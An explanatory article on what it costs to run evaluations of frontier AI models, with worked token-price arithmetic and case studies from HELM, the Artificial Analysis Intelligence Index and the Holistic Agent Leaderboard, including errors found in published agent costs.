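# The cost of running evaluations on frontier AI models

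## What an evaluation is billed for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do, and it produces scores or findings. Developers evaluate their own models during training and before release. Government institutes, independent research groups and benchmarking firms also test them.

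Whoever runs an evaluation pays for some mix of model usage, computing hardware and human work, and the amounts vary enormously. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs published in April on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists 12 cents for the cheapest entry on a set of scientific coding problems and about $9,500 for one system's attempts to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The same short formula covers both costs.

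### The vocabulary, in one small example

Suppose a team wants to know how good a model is at chemistry. It writes 500 questions, each with a reference answer, and sets a scoring rule. Each question is a *task*, and the whole set with its scoring rule is a *benchmark*. One attempt by the model at one question is a *run*, and a *pass* is 500 runs, one for each question. The model answers in free text, so the team has another model, the *judge model*, compare each answer with the reference.

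Next the team adds a benchmark in which the model must repair faulty chemistry software by opening files, running commands, reading the error messages and trying again. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is an *agent*, and the software that gives it the tools, instructions and memory is its *scaffold*. The two benchmarks, run together and reported as one campaign, form a *suite*. A real example is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks, including 3,000 factual questions and 66 command-line tasks, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

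Other sources use different terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and uses "agent harness" as another name for a scaffold. The Hugging Face survey uses "run" for a full pass through a benchmark. The highest price it gives for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a coding benchmark, is $1,600, which covers attempts at 50 software issues. Each attempt therefore cost $32, and budgeting $1,600 per attempt would overestimate the cost by a factor of 50.

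A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and providers bill by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token of English at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Providers sell access to their models through an interface (an API) and quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. The *API cost* of an evaluation is the total charge for its input and output tokens at those rates.

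### The cost identity

With these terms, the cost of putting one model through one benchmark is:

> total cost = tasks × runs per task × (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price + hardware time + grading) + fixed costs of building tasks and infrastructure

Everything inside the parentheses is an average for one run. For a suite, the evaluator calculates the multiplied part separately for each benchmark and adds the results, because the averages for a factual question and a day-long programming task are very different.

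*Input tokens* are the text sent to the model: the instructions, the question and any attached documents. For an agent they also include the record of its earlier steps, which the scaffold sends again at each new step. Much of this repeated text can be sent as *cached input*, which the provider has already processed and bills at a large discount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page of a model from September 2026, lists $10 per million tokens for ordinary input and $1 for cached input. Input written to the cache costs $12.50 per million. A 10,000-token set of instructions therefore costs 10 cents per use without caching. With caching it costs 12.5 cents for the first use and 1 cent for each reuse, so caching is cheaper from the second use. The identity has no separate term for cache writes, and the simplest treatment is to count them as input at the higher rate.

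*Output tokens* include the intermediate reasoning that current models write before they answer, and providers charge for it even when the user never sees it. All major providers did this as of February 2026, according to *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software, Inspect. How much a model reasons depends partly on a *reasoning effort* setting. OpenAI notes in its rate card for business customers that a higher setting doesn't change the price per token but can raise the total cost, because the model uses more tokens.

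The prices in the formula are mostly constant, but GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates double, and its output rate rises by half, for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Tools can also carry separate fees. In November 2026, web searches cost $10 per thousand on OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, plus the cost of the tokens they bring in.

*Hardware time* adds no separate charge for the chemistry questions, because the token price already covers the provider's processors. It is billed separately when the task needs its own computer. An agent repairing software, for example, works in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. OpenAI lists a price of 12 cents for 20 minutes of a sandbox with 4 GB of memory, so 500 one-hour runs would add $180. Hardware becomes a major expense when the task involves training a model on a GPU, the type of processor that most AI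 work uses. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model and hosts it pays for GPU rental instead of tokens.

*Grading* can cost almost nothing or as much as the run itself. Anthropic describes code-based checks as fast and cheap, judge models as more expensive, and human graders as expensive and slow. Judge models also vary widely in cost. In PaperBench, the 2025 benchmark behind the $9,500 figure above, one run cost about $400 in API fees, and grading it with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost $66. The Hugging Face survey puts grading with the larger o1 at about $830 per paper, twice the cost of the run.

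All of these are marginal costs, incurred again with each run. The last term of the identity is a fixed cost, which the team pays before the first run and does not pay again when it tests a second model. It covers writing the tasks, checking them, measuring how people do on them, and setting up the software that launches runs and stores the results. Checking the tasks takes real work. Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, along with a worked solution that proves each task solvable. It also warns that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many runs, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

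### Five hundred questions at $10 and $50

Suppose each question in the chemistry benchmark, with its instructions, takes 1,000 input tokens (about 750 words), and the model produces 10,000 output tokens in response, nearly all of them reasoning. The team runs the benchmark once, without caching, on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

- Input: 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 tokens, which cost $5.
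- Output: 500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 tokens, which cost $250.

The total is $255, or 51 cents a question, and output accounts for 98% of it. There are ten times as many output tokens as input tokens, and each costs five times as much, so output costs fifty times as much as input. Halving the instructions would save the team $2.50, while halving the length of the model's reasoning would save $125. These proportions apply to short questions with long answers, and they can be quite different for agents, whose input grows with every step.

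A judge model adds little to the cost here. If it reads 1,000 tokens per answer and writes 200, and the team uses GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 per million, grading all 500 answers costs $2. Fixed costs can be much larger. Suppose writing and checking the questions cost $20,000, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic. The first model then costs $20,257 to evaluate and each later one costs $257. Over ten models, the average is $2,257. Each of these three figures is a defensible answer to what the benchmark costs, even if everyone agrees on prices.

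And the price does move. OpenAI sells the same model at half the standard rate to customers who submit requests in batches and wait for the results, and at double the rate to those who want them fast. Here is the API cost of the same pass, without the judge, at rates listed in November 2026:

| Model and service | Input / output price per million | Cost of the pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $20 / $100 | $510 |
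| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $10 / $50 | $255 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 / $40 | $204 |
| GPT-6 Astra, batch | $5 / $25 | $127.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | $4 / $20 | $102 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, standard | $2 / $10 | $51 |

The table holds token counts constant, but they vary in real comparisons because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and reason at different lengths. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each at its highest effort, had the same score on its index. Both had list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but an average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable, largely because Fable generated 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000.

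### List price, price paid and compute cost

Reports use the word "cost" for three different amounts of money, often without saying which.

The *list price* is the cost of an evaluation at the provider's published rates. Most public figures are list prices, and they are usually calculated, so they may not match any invoice. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* multiplies token counts by either the developer's own API rate or the median rate across the companies that host the model. For caching, the firm uses a typical cache hit rate from live measurements instead of the rate during the evaluation. This is a sensible way to compare models because it removes the effect of luck with the cache, but the published cost can differ from the firm's own bill. Inspect, the UK institute's software, calculates costs from a price table that the user supplies, so its dollar figures are only as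 current as that table.

The *price paid* is what the evaluator spends after negotiated discounts and free credits. It can be zero even when usage is heavy. In March 2026 an intruder stole an access key from METR, an independent evaluator in the United States, and over three weeks used up credits on publicly available models that METR (2026) valued at about $600,000. METR had paid nothing for the credits because the developer had granted them for free. It lists the lack of a bill among the reasons it was slow to notice the theft, since its spending had no natural ceiling. The theft did not involve an evaluation, but METR, which accepts no funding from AI companies, also makes significant use of free tokens in its evaluations. An outside group that used METR's API spending to estimate the cost of repeating its work could therefore budget far too little.

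The *compute cost* is what the developer spends on chips, power and data centres to process the tokens. This is the relevant amount when a developer tests its own model, since it doesn't buy tokens from itself at retail. The developer may also count the sales it could have made by using the same processors to serve customers. Outsiders can put only a loose upper limit on the compute cost. Sacra, an investment-research firm, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, but cautions that this ratio doesn't give a gross margin because the spending covers more than serving customers. The ratio suggests that a dollar of sales took, on average, less than about 58 cents of computing to serve. If API sales were typical of the company's business, which the ratio cannot establish, $255 of Claude Fable 5.1 usage at list price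 cost Anthropic less than about $148 to provide.

### Dollars, tokens and GPU-hours

Some reports avoid the problem with prices by giving the number of tokens or *GPU-hours* used. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor. MLE-Bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, gives an agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, so one pass took 1,800 GPU-hours. With o1-preview, it also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The Hugging Face survey prices the hardware at $1.50 an hour, or $2,700 in total, and the whole pass at roughly $5,500, which leaves about $2,800 for the tokens.

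Somebody deciding whether to approve the project needs the $5,500 figure, but it goes out of date the fastest and depends on an assumed rental rate that another lab may not get. The token counts stay useful longer because anyone can multiply them by current prices, provided the model is the same or behaves much like it. A lab can use the GPU-hours to work out how many processors to reserve and for how long. The GPU-hours should be reported with the type of chip, since the same survey lists the more powerful H100 at $2.50 an hour. None of the three figures can replace the others here, and the token counts and GPU-hours each leave out half of the bill.

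### What has to stand beside a reported cost

A benchmark's cost is useful for planning only if the reader also knows which model was run and at what reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 82 cents per task on low effort and $3.26 on maximum. The model's name doesn't always determine the price. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, passes many questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, which have their own prices. Inspect prices each request at the rates of the model that served it, if the provider reports which model that was.

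The date of a cost figure matters because prices fall and accounting changes. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If the token counts hold, the chemistry pass would cost a fifth less. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began including cached input in its reported costs, so its earlier and later figures are not directly comparable, even for a model whose price did not change.

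For agents, the scaffold can affect cost more than either. The Hugging Face survey cites Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, in which the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

The *token budget* is the most tokens an agent may use on a task before the software stops it. Evaluators should report which tokens count towards it. Inspect's limit covers all tokens by default, but users can also count only output tokens or weight input tokens at a tenth, according to UK AISI's manual. At GPT-6 Astra's standard rates, 500,000 tokens cost $25 if they are all output and 50 cents if they are all cached input.

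## Estimating the cost of a broad benchmark suite

A suite's cost is easy to calculate from the cost identity once the token counts are known, but those counts are hard to get before running anything. Published accounts of earlier suites help, though their numbers are easy to misinterpret.

### HELM in 2022

HELM, a suite that Stanford University released in 2022, put 30 language models through 42 scenarios, such as answering exam questions and summarising news. Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, list the queries, tokens and cost for each model. These are six of the rows:

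| Model | Queries | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 591,384 | 327 million | $10,926 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | 606,253 | 422 million | $8,440 |
| ada (OpenAI) | 604,253 | 423 million | $169 |
| code-cushman-001 (OpenAI) | 59,751 | 43 million | $85 |
| BLOOM (open weights) | 849,303 | 581 million | 4,200 GPU-hours |
| GPT-NeoX (open weights) | 849,830 | 599 million | 540 GPU-hours |

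People usually quote HELM's costs as the ranges in this table, $85 to $10,926 per model in API costs and 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for open models. The $85 figure is misleading because it is for a coding model that received about a tenth as many queries as the models listed near it. The cheapest model evaluated on the text tests was OpenAI's text-ada-001, at $168.

API costs varied mostly because models had different prices per token. Davinci and ada processed nearly the same amount of text, but davinci cost $20 per million tokens and ada cost 40 cents. Token counts varied little because HELM kept answers short. A typical prompt held five solved examples and one new question, and the software cut the answer off after a fixed number of tokens, such as 5 for a question from one truthfulness test or 128 for a news summary. The next model's price per token would therefore have been enough for a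 good estimate of its API cost.

The total is less certain. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts it at roughly $100,000. In the paper's own table, the 17 models with API prices add up to $43,230, and the ten open models used 19,500 GPU-hours. The total reaches $100,000 only if a GPU-hour costs about $2.90. At $2.50, the survey's rate for an H100, it is about $92,000, and at $1.50 it is about $72,500. The table lists no cost for three more models because their developers covered it. The API providers also gave Stanford credits, so $100,000 is closer to what an outside group would have paid to repeat the work than to what Stanford spent. Later researchers got nearly the same ranking of models with a small fraction of the computing.

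### The Intelligence Index in 2026

Current models write as much as they need to, and agents decide for themselves how many steps to take, so a price list no longer predicts the bill. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best-documented current case. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, and Artificial Analysis gives these task counts and weights for version 5.0.1:

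| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks × runs per task | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | 91 × 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 × 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 × 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 132 × 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 × 3 | 10% |
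| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 70 × 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 × 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 1,000 × 1 | 10% |

That makes 6,252 runs for each model and effort setting. Nearly half are factual questions from AA-Omniscience. AA-Briefcase supplies only 91 runs but has the same weight in the score.

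The weights matter for cost too. The firm publishes an average called *cost per task*. According to Artificial Analysis, it prices each benchmark's ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answer tokens, divides by the number of tasks in that benchmark, and then applies the weights:

> cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight × cost of the benchmark ÷ its number of tasks)

It is tempting to multiply this number by the number of tasks to get the total bill, but the result can be far too high. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort costs $6.24 per task, as listed by Artificial Analysis. Multiplied by 5,156 tasks, that would be about $32,000. But the model used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens. Even if OpenAI charged the ordinary $10 per million for every input token, the whole index would cost $16,800 for input and $2,715 for output, or $19,515.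 If 90% of the input came from the cache at $1 per million, the total would be about $5,900. (Both totals leave out the surcharge on very long requests and the premium on cache writes.)

The weighted average is so much higher than the plain one because a few expensive tasks are heavily weighted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a cost of $22.30 per AA-Briefcase task for Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026. At a weight of 15%, that benchmark would add $3.35 to the model's cost per task. Running all 91 AA-Briefcase tasks would cost $2,029. An evaluator can use cost per task to compare models on the same version of the suite, but needs the token totals or the cost of each benchmark to budget a run.

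Cached input has a large effect on all these figures. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of cache reads from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that this lowered the cost per task by about $1.40, to $3.76. That saving implies roughly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task, which cost about 47 cents at the new rate and would cost almost $19 at the ordinary input price. Ignoring the cache discount would therefore raise the estimate from $3.76 to about $22 per task. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) prices its runs without the discount because its team could not be sure how providers' caches would behave. This method gives a safe upper limit, but for a suite with many agentic tasks, the limit can be several times the actual cost.

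Published prices allow a rough projection of what the newest models would cost to evaluate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If it used as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, it would cost at most about $5 per task. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2's one-fifth price cut also covers cache reads, so the $10.85 per task that Fable 5.1 costs at its second-highest effort setting would fall to about $8.70. Artificial Analysis found in November that Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon.

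Token counts often change between releases, though. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task, despite the cheaper cache. The projections for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are good enough for a draft budget, but figures from a pilot should replace them.

### Why equal scores come with unequal bills

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied in September at equal list prices and very unequal costs, make a good example. The token counts in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) make it possible to split the two costs:

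| Per task, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Cost of output at $50 per million | $1.35 | $3.90 |
| Remainder: input, including the cache | $1.91 | $3.73 |
| Total | $3.26 | $7.63 |

Output accounts for $2.55 of the $4.37 gap. Input accounts for the rest, even though Fable's cache reads cost a quarter as much as Astra's, probably because Fable takes more turns. On GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks that was then part of the index, Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Fable averaged 60. Each turn resends the earlier ones, so extra turns add input as well as output.

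Higher token prices can also outweigh lower token use. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 produced 48 million tokens on the index and GPT-5.1 produced 81 million, but the Claude run cost $1,498 and the GPT run $859. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. Sol's input and output prices are a fifth of Astra's, which alone would cut the cost to 20%. The rest of the saving comes from lower token use or cheaper caching.

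Differences of this size are common. In early 2026, three models scored between 50 and 53 on the index, but *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that running it cost $547 for GLM-5, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. A budget for "one frontier model" that doesn't specify which could be wrong by a factor of four or five.

### Costs from different versions of the index

The cost per task of Claude Fable 5.1 rose steeply in about two months, while Anthropic's prices for it stayed the same:

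| Index version | Score, maximum effort | Cost per task, second-highest effort | Cost per task, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (1 September 2026) | 66 | $2.72 | $3.76 |
| 4.3 (9 September 2026) | 53 | | $7.63 |
| 5.0 (from 27 October 2026) | 49 | $10.85 | about $13 |

The last figure is an inference. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cost of $4.47 at low effort and reports that the most expensive setting costs 2.9 times as much as the cheapest. The $10.85 at the top of that page matches the second-highest setting, which scored slightly better than the maximum. That figure and the $3.76 from September differ in effort setting as well as version.

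The tasks in the suite changed between these estimates. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that models had largely solved. Version 4.3 followed within days, introducing a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replacing a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. The doubling from $3.76 to $7.63 therefore spans two updates, and AA-Briefcase, which contributed roughly $3.35, could account for most of it. Version 5 then added two agent benchmarks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science.

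The definition of the average has also changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it described the metric as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. The current definition uses the weights.

A model's published cost can change even without a new version. Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June and $2.75 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September it cost $3.14. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had issued a minor update that replaced the judge models and moved one benchmark to a different version.

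Older totals also need to be compared with care. In 2025 the index cost $109 to run on GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, and in January 2026 it cost $2,322 on GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder. Reasoning accounts for much of the increase. The 2025 article reports that the firm spent about $5,200 evaluating 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 evaluating more than 80 others. But the suite also changed between the two dates, and the totals alone don't show how much of the increase came from each cause. The only clean comparison is between models run on the same version of the suite, at stated effort settings, on nearby dates.

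### Estimating the bill from a pilot

A pilot is a small trial of the suite, used to estimate the cost of the full run. It must use the same model, reasoning effort and prompts as the real evaluation. In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), 20 model configurations each answered the same 9,600 queries, and the compute they needed ranged from 48 to 894 GPU-hours. Effort settings matter nearly as much. On the early September index, Fable 5.1 produced 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum.

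Suppose the team with the chemistry questions now wants a suite of three benchmarks. It draws 50 tasks at random from each, runs them once on GPT-6.2 Astra, and takes the average token counts from the provider's usage records. It then multiplies each average by the number of runs planned for that benchmark:

| Benchmark | Planned runs | Input / output tokens per run | Cost per run | Cost of the benchmark |
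|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 3,000 | 300 / 1,500 | 6.2 cents | $187 |
| Chemistry questions | 500 | 1,000 / 10,000 | 40.8 cents | $204 |
| Long documents (100 tasks, 5 runs each) | 500 | 60,000 / 8,000 | 80 cents | $400 |
| Total | 4,000 | | | $791 |

The pilot costs about $64. The team should estimate the cost of each benchmark separately and add the estimates only at the end. If it pooled all 150 pilot runs, it would get an average of 42 cents, which multiplied by 4,000 gives $1,694. That is more than twice the right answer, because the pilot contains equal numbers of long documents and factual questions, while the suite contains fewer long documents than factual questions.

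The $400 estimate for documents assumes no caching. The model reads each document five times, so caching could make the real cost much lower. The team should count on that saving only if a trial with repeated runs, timed like the real ones, shows cache reads in the usage records.

A more serious problem is that a few hard questions can take far more output tokens than the rest. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports typical reasoning lengths of about 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. Suppose 95% of the chemistry questions take 6,000 output tokens and the other 5% take 86,000. The average is 10,000, as in the table. But a pilot of 20 questions has a 36% chance of containing none of the long ones, and the team would then budget $124 for a benchmark that costs $204. The chance falls to 8% with 50 questions and to less than 1% with 100. A larger pilot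 doesn't help if the team uses the median, which stays at 6,000.

The team can estimate a rough range for each average by adding and subtracting twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pilot tasks. In this example the standard deviation is about 17,400 tokens, so 50 questions give an average of 10,000 tokens, plus or minus about 4,900. The estimated cost of the chemistry benchmark is then $204, plus or minus $99. Quadrupling the pilot to 200 questions halves the uncertainty, and the team can reuse those answers in the real evaluation if it changes nothing afterwards.

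For the same number of calls, a team that only wants to estimate the total cost will usually learn more by running more problems than by repeating the same ones. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) ran each model eight times on every problem in samples of up to 128 problems, which also shows how much the cost of a single problem varies between runs.

Failed calls also add to the cost. Artificial Analysis retries a call up to 30 times when the API fails, and reviews by hand any question that still has no answer. A connection that fails immediately may cost nothing, but the evaluator still pays for the model's reasoning when the answer comes back in the wrong format. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), the main experiment cost $5.35 for 16,564 calls, while the follow-up experiments cost about $45, partly because of retries after badly formatted answers and partly because they used more expensive models.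 The team can make a first estimate of the retry rate from the pilot's log. If 5% of the runs in the example need a second attempt at full price, the bill rises by $40. Mistakes in the team's setup can cost more, since a wrong prompt can invalidate an entire pass.

The final cost is judge models, which are easy to forget because published costs often leave them out. The Intelligence Index's formula for cost per task, for example, counts the tested model's tokens but not judges or sandboxes. Judging can be cheap even at a large scale. *VLURes* (2025) estimates $1,191 for grading 1.28 million outputs with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Input made up 97% of that cost, because the judge read hundreds of tokens per call and wrote only about five. Judging costs more when the judge has to explain its verdicts or check many criteria separately. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, so five runs of each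 task require 6,375 verdicts per model.

If GPT-6.2 Sol is again the judge for the three-benchmark suite, grading the 3,500 short answers costs $14, at the same 0.4 cents each. The judge checks each of the 500 document answers against 12 criteria in separate calls, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 200 per call, which adds $48. The total of $62 adds about 8% to the $791 cost of running the suite. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the judge, the same grading costs $248. A panel of three such judges grading every answer costs $744, almost as much as running the suite.

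## Estimating the cost of agent evaluations

Agent tasks are the hardest part of an evaluation suite to price. The agent determines how many steps it takes, and each step costs more than the last because the scaffold resends the full transcript so far.

### How input grows with each step

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The first step sends 2,000 tokens, the second sends 4,000 and the hundredth sends 200,000. The total is:

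> total input = tokens added per step × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2

Input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For 100 steps it comes to 2,000 × 5,050, or 10.1 million tokens, which cost $101 at GPT-6 Astra's ordinary rate of $10 per million. Only 200,000 of those tokens are new. The other 9.9 million are repeats, which is why caching matters so much for agents. At the same model's cache rates:

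- New text: 200,000 tokens written to the cache at $12.50 per million cost $2.50.
- Repeated text: 9.9 million tokens read from the cache at $1 per million cost $9.90.

With caching, input costs $12.40, about an eighth of the price without it. The model's 50,000 output tokens add $2.50, for a total of $14.90. Output is 17% of the bill, compared with 98% for the chemistry questions.

Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the amount of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of steps. A 200-step run sends 40.2 million input tokens, which would cost $44.80 at the same cache rates. On GPT-6 Astra the run actually costs about $68, because OpenAI adds a surcharge to requests of more than 272,000 tokens, and every step after the 136th exceeds that limit. This is about five and a half times the cost of a 100-step run. A cache failure late in a run is also expensive. Input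 for the hundredth step costs 22 cents if the cache works and $2.50 if the provider has deleted the cached text and has to store it again.

Measured token use follows this pattern loosely. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin et al., 2026), a benchmark of investigations into natural disasters, tested one agent with a limit of 12 turns and another with no limit. On average, the first made 10 tool calls and used 102,000 input tokens per task. The second made 15 calls and used 212,000 tokens, so 50% more calls roughly doubled the input.

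A scaffold can slow the growth by shortening the record during a task, but this doesn't always save money. When Cui and colleagues compressed the record aggressively, the agent made twice as many tool calls as with the full record, apparently to recover the removed information. Total input was slightly higher, and the number of tokens read from the cache fell from 81,000 to 11,000 per task. At GPT-6 Astra's rates for ordinary and cached input, each task would have cost about $1.78 with the compressed record and $1.08 with the full one.

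### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) details the cost of running agents on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per run.

HAL tests combinations of a model and a scaffold. Most benchmarks used a scaffold built for that kind of task, three also had a general-purpose one, and one web benchmark had two specialised scaffolds. The team used token prices from 24 September 2025. It ran most combinations only once because repeats were too expensive. It left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, which would have cost an estimated $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

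The average pass cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, but these averages leave out most of the variation. The table shows the price ranges that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* took from the live leaderboard in April 2026 and the top scores on Princeton University's *HAL* site. Where two agents tied for the top score, it shows the cheaper one.

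| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest pass | Most expensive pass | Highest-scoring pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | 33.3% for $11.69 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31 | $180 | 56.0% for $11.36 |
| SciCode (scientific algorithms) | 65 | $0.12 | $625 | 9.2% for $1.74 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $2 | $510 | 77.8% for $87.16 |
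| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | 72.0% for $463.90 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | 42.3% for $171.07 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $7.80 | $2,829 | 74.5% for $178.20 |

The survey gives no range for the other two benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which consists of web errands, the best agent scored 38.8% for $15.15, while Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort scored 13.75% for $779.72. On USACO, which consists of programming contest problems, the three best agents cost between $24.60 and $116.63.

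Knowing only that a benchmark "costs up to $1,600" gives little idea of what a particular agent will cost to run on it. The table also can't be used to price this autumn's frontier models, because Princeton University has paused adding new models to the leaderboard while it studies reliability.

### Errors in published agent costs

Some of the highest prices in HAL are wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, went back to HAL's logs in November and recalculated the cost of each pass from its token counts, using this formula:

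> cost = (input − cache reads − cache writes) × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price

The formula subtracts the cached tokens because its input count already includes them. Without the subtraction, the estimate for the 100-step example would be $113.40 ($101 for the input plus $12.40 for the cache), about nine times the correct amount. Srinivasan and Menzies found two passes whose logs fit this kind of double counting. The published cost of one was $489.29, 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76. The published cost of the other was too high by a factor of 9.9.

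Outdated prices caused a different error. The recorded costs for 16 passes with OpenAI's o3 used rates of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, although OpenAI had since cut them to $2 and $8. The $2,829 GAIA pass in the table used o3. If it was one of the 16, its tokens would have cost about $566 at the lower rates.

Most of the published costs are about right. Across 333 passes, the median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, and 95% of the ratios were 5.00 or lower. The errors matter most at the top of each range, the number people tend to quote. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their costs for SWE-Agent, a software repair scaffold, ignored its cache discounts, so the $1,600 for SWE-bench Verified Mini is probably too high as well. After the recalculation, 34 passes through 48 of that benchmark's tasks cost $5,400 in total, an average of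 $159 per pass or $3.31 per run. These averages are a much better starting point for a budget than the $1,600.

### What the extra money bought

In HAL's results, agents that cost more to run often didn't score higher. An agent is on the *Pareto frontier* of cost and accuracy if no cheaper agent does at least as well. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model was on this frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. On SciCode, two agents tied at 9.2%, one for $1.74 and the other for $111.11.

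More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. In 21 of 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher effort setting, the higher one scored the same or worse. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.11% for $412.42 without extra reasoning, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*, and 42.22% for $509.95 at high effort, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*. The gap is four of 45 papers, and each setting was run only once, so it could easily be luck. On AssistantBench, going from no extra reasoning to high effort doubled the cost and nearly doubled the score, from 7.26% to 13.75%.

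I would be careful about applying the effort result to current models, because "high" effort for the Claude models in HAL meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is very low by late-2026 standards. Newer evidence suggests the opposite, at least for some work. When Cui and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at several settings, its main score rose from 51.3 with no extra reasoning to 73.8 at high effort, while tokens per task rose from 97,000 to 174,000. Medium effort scored 63.1 but used more tokens than high effort, 206,000 per task, because the agent took more steps.

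On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, which suggests that not all of the spending was wasted. Much of the waste came from high token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and token use for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than the specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but usually less accurate.

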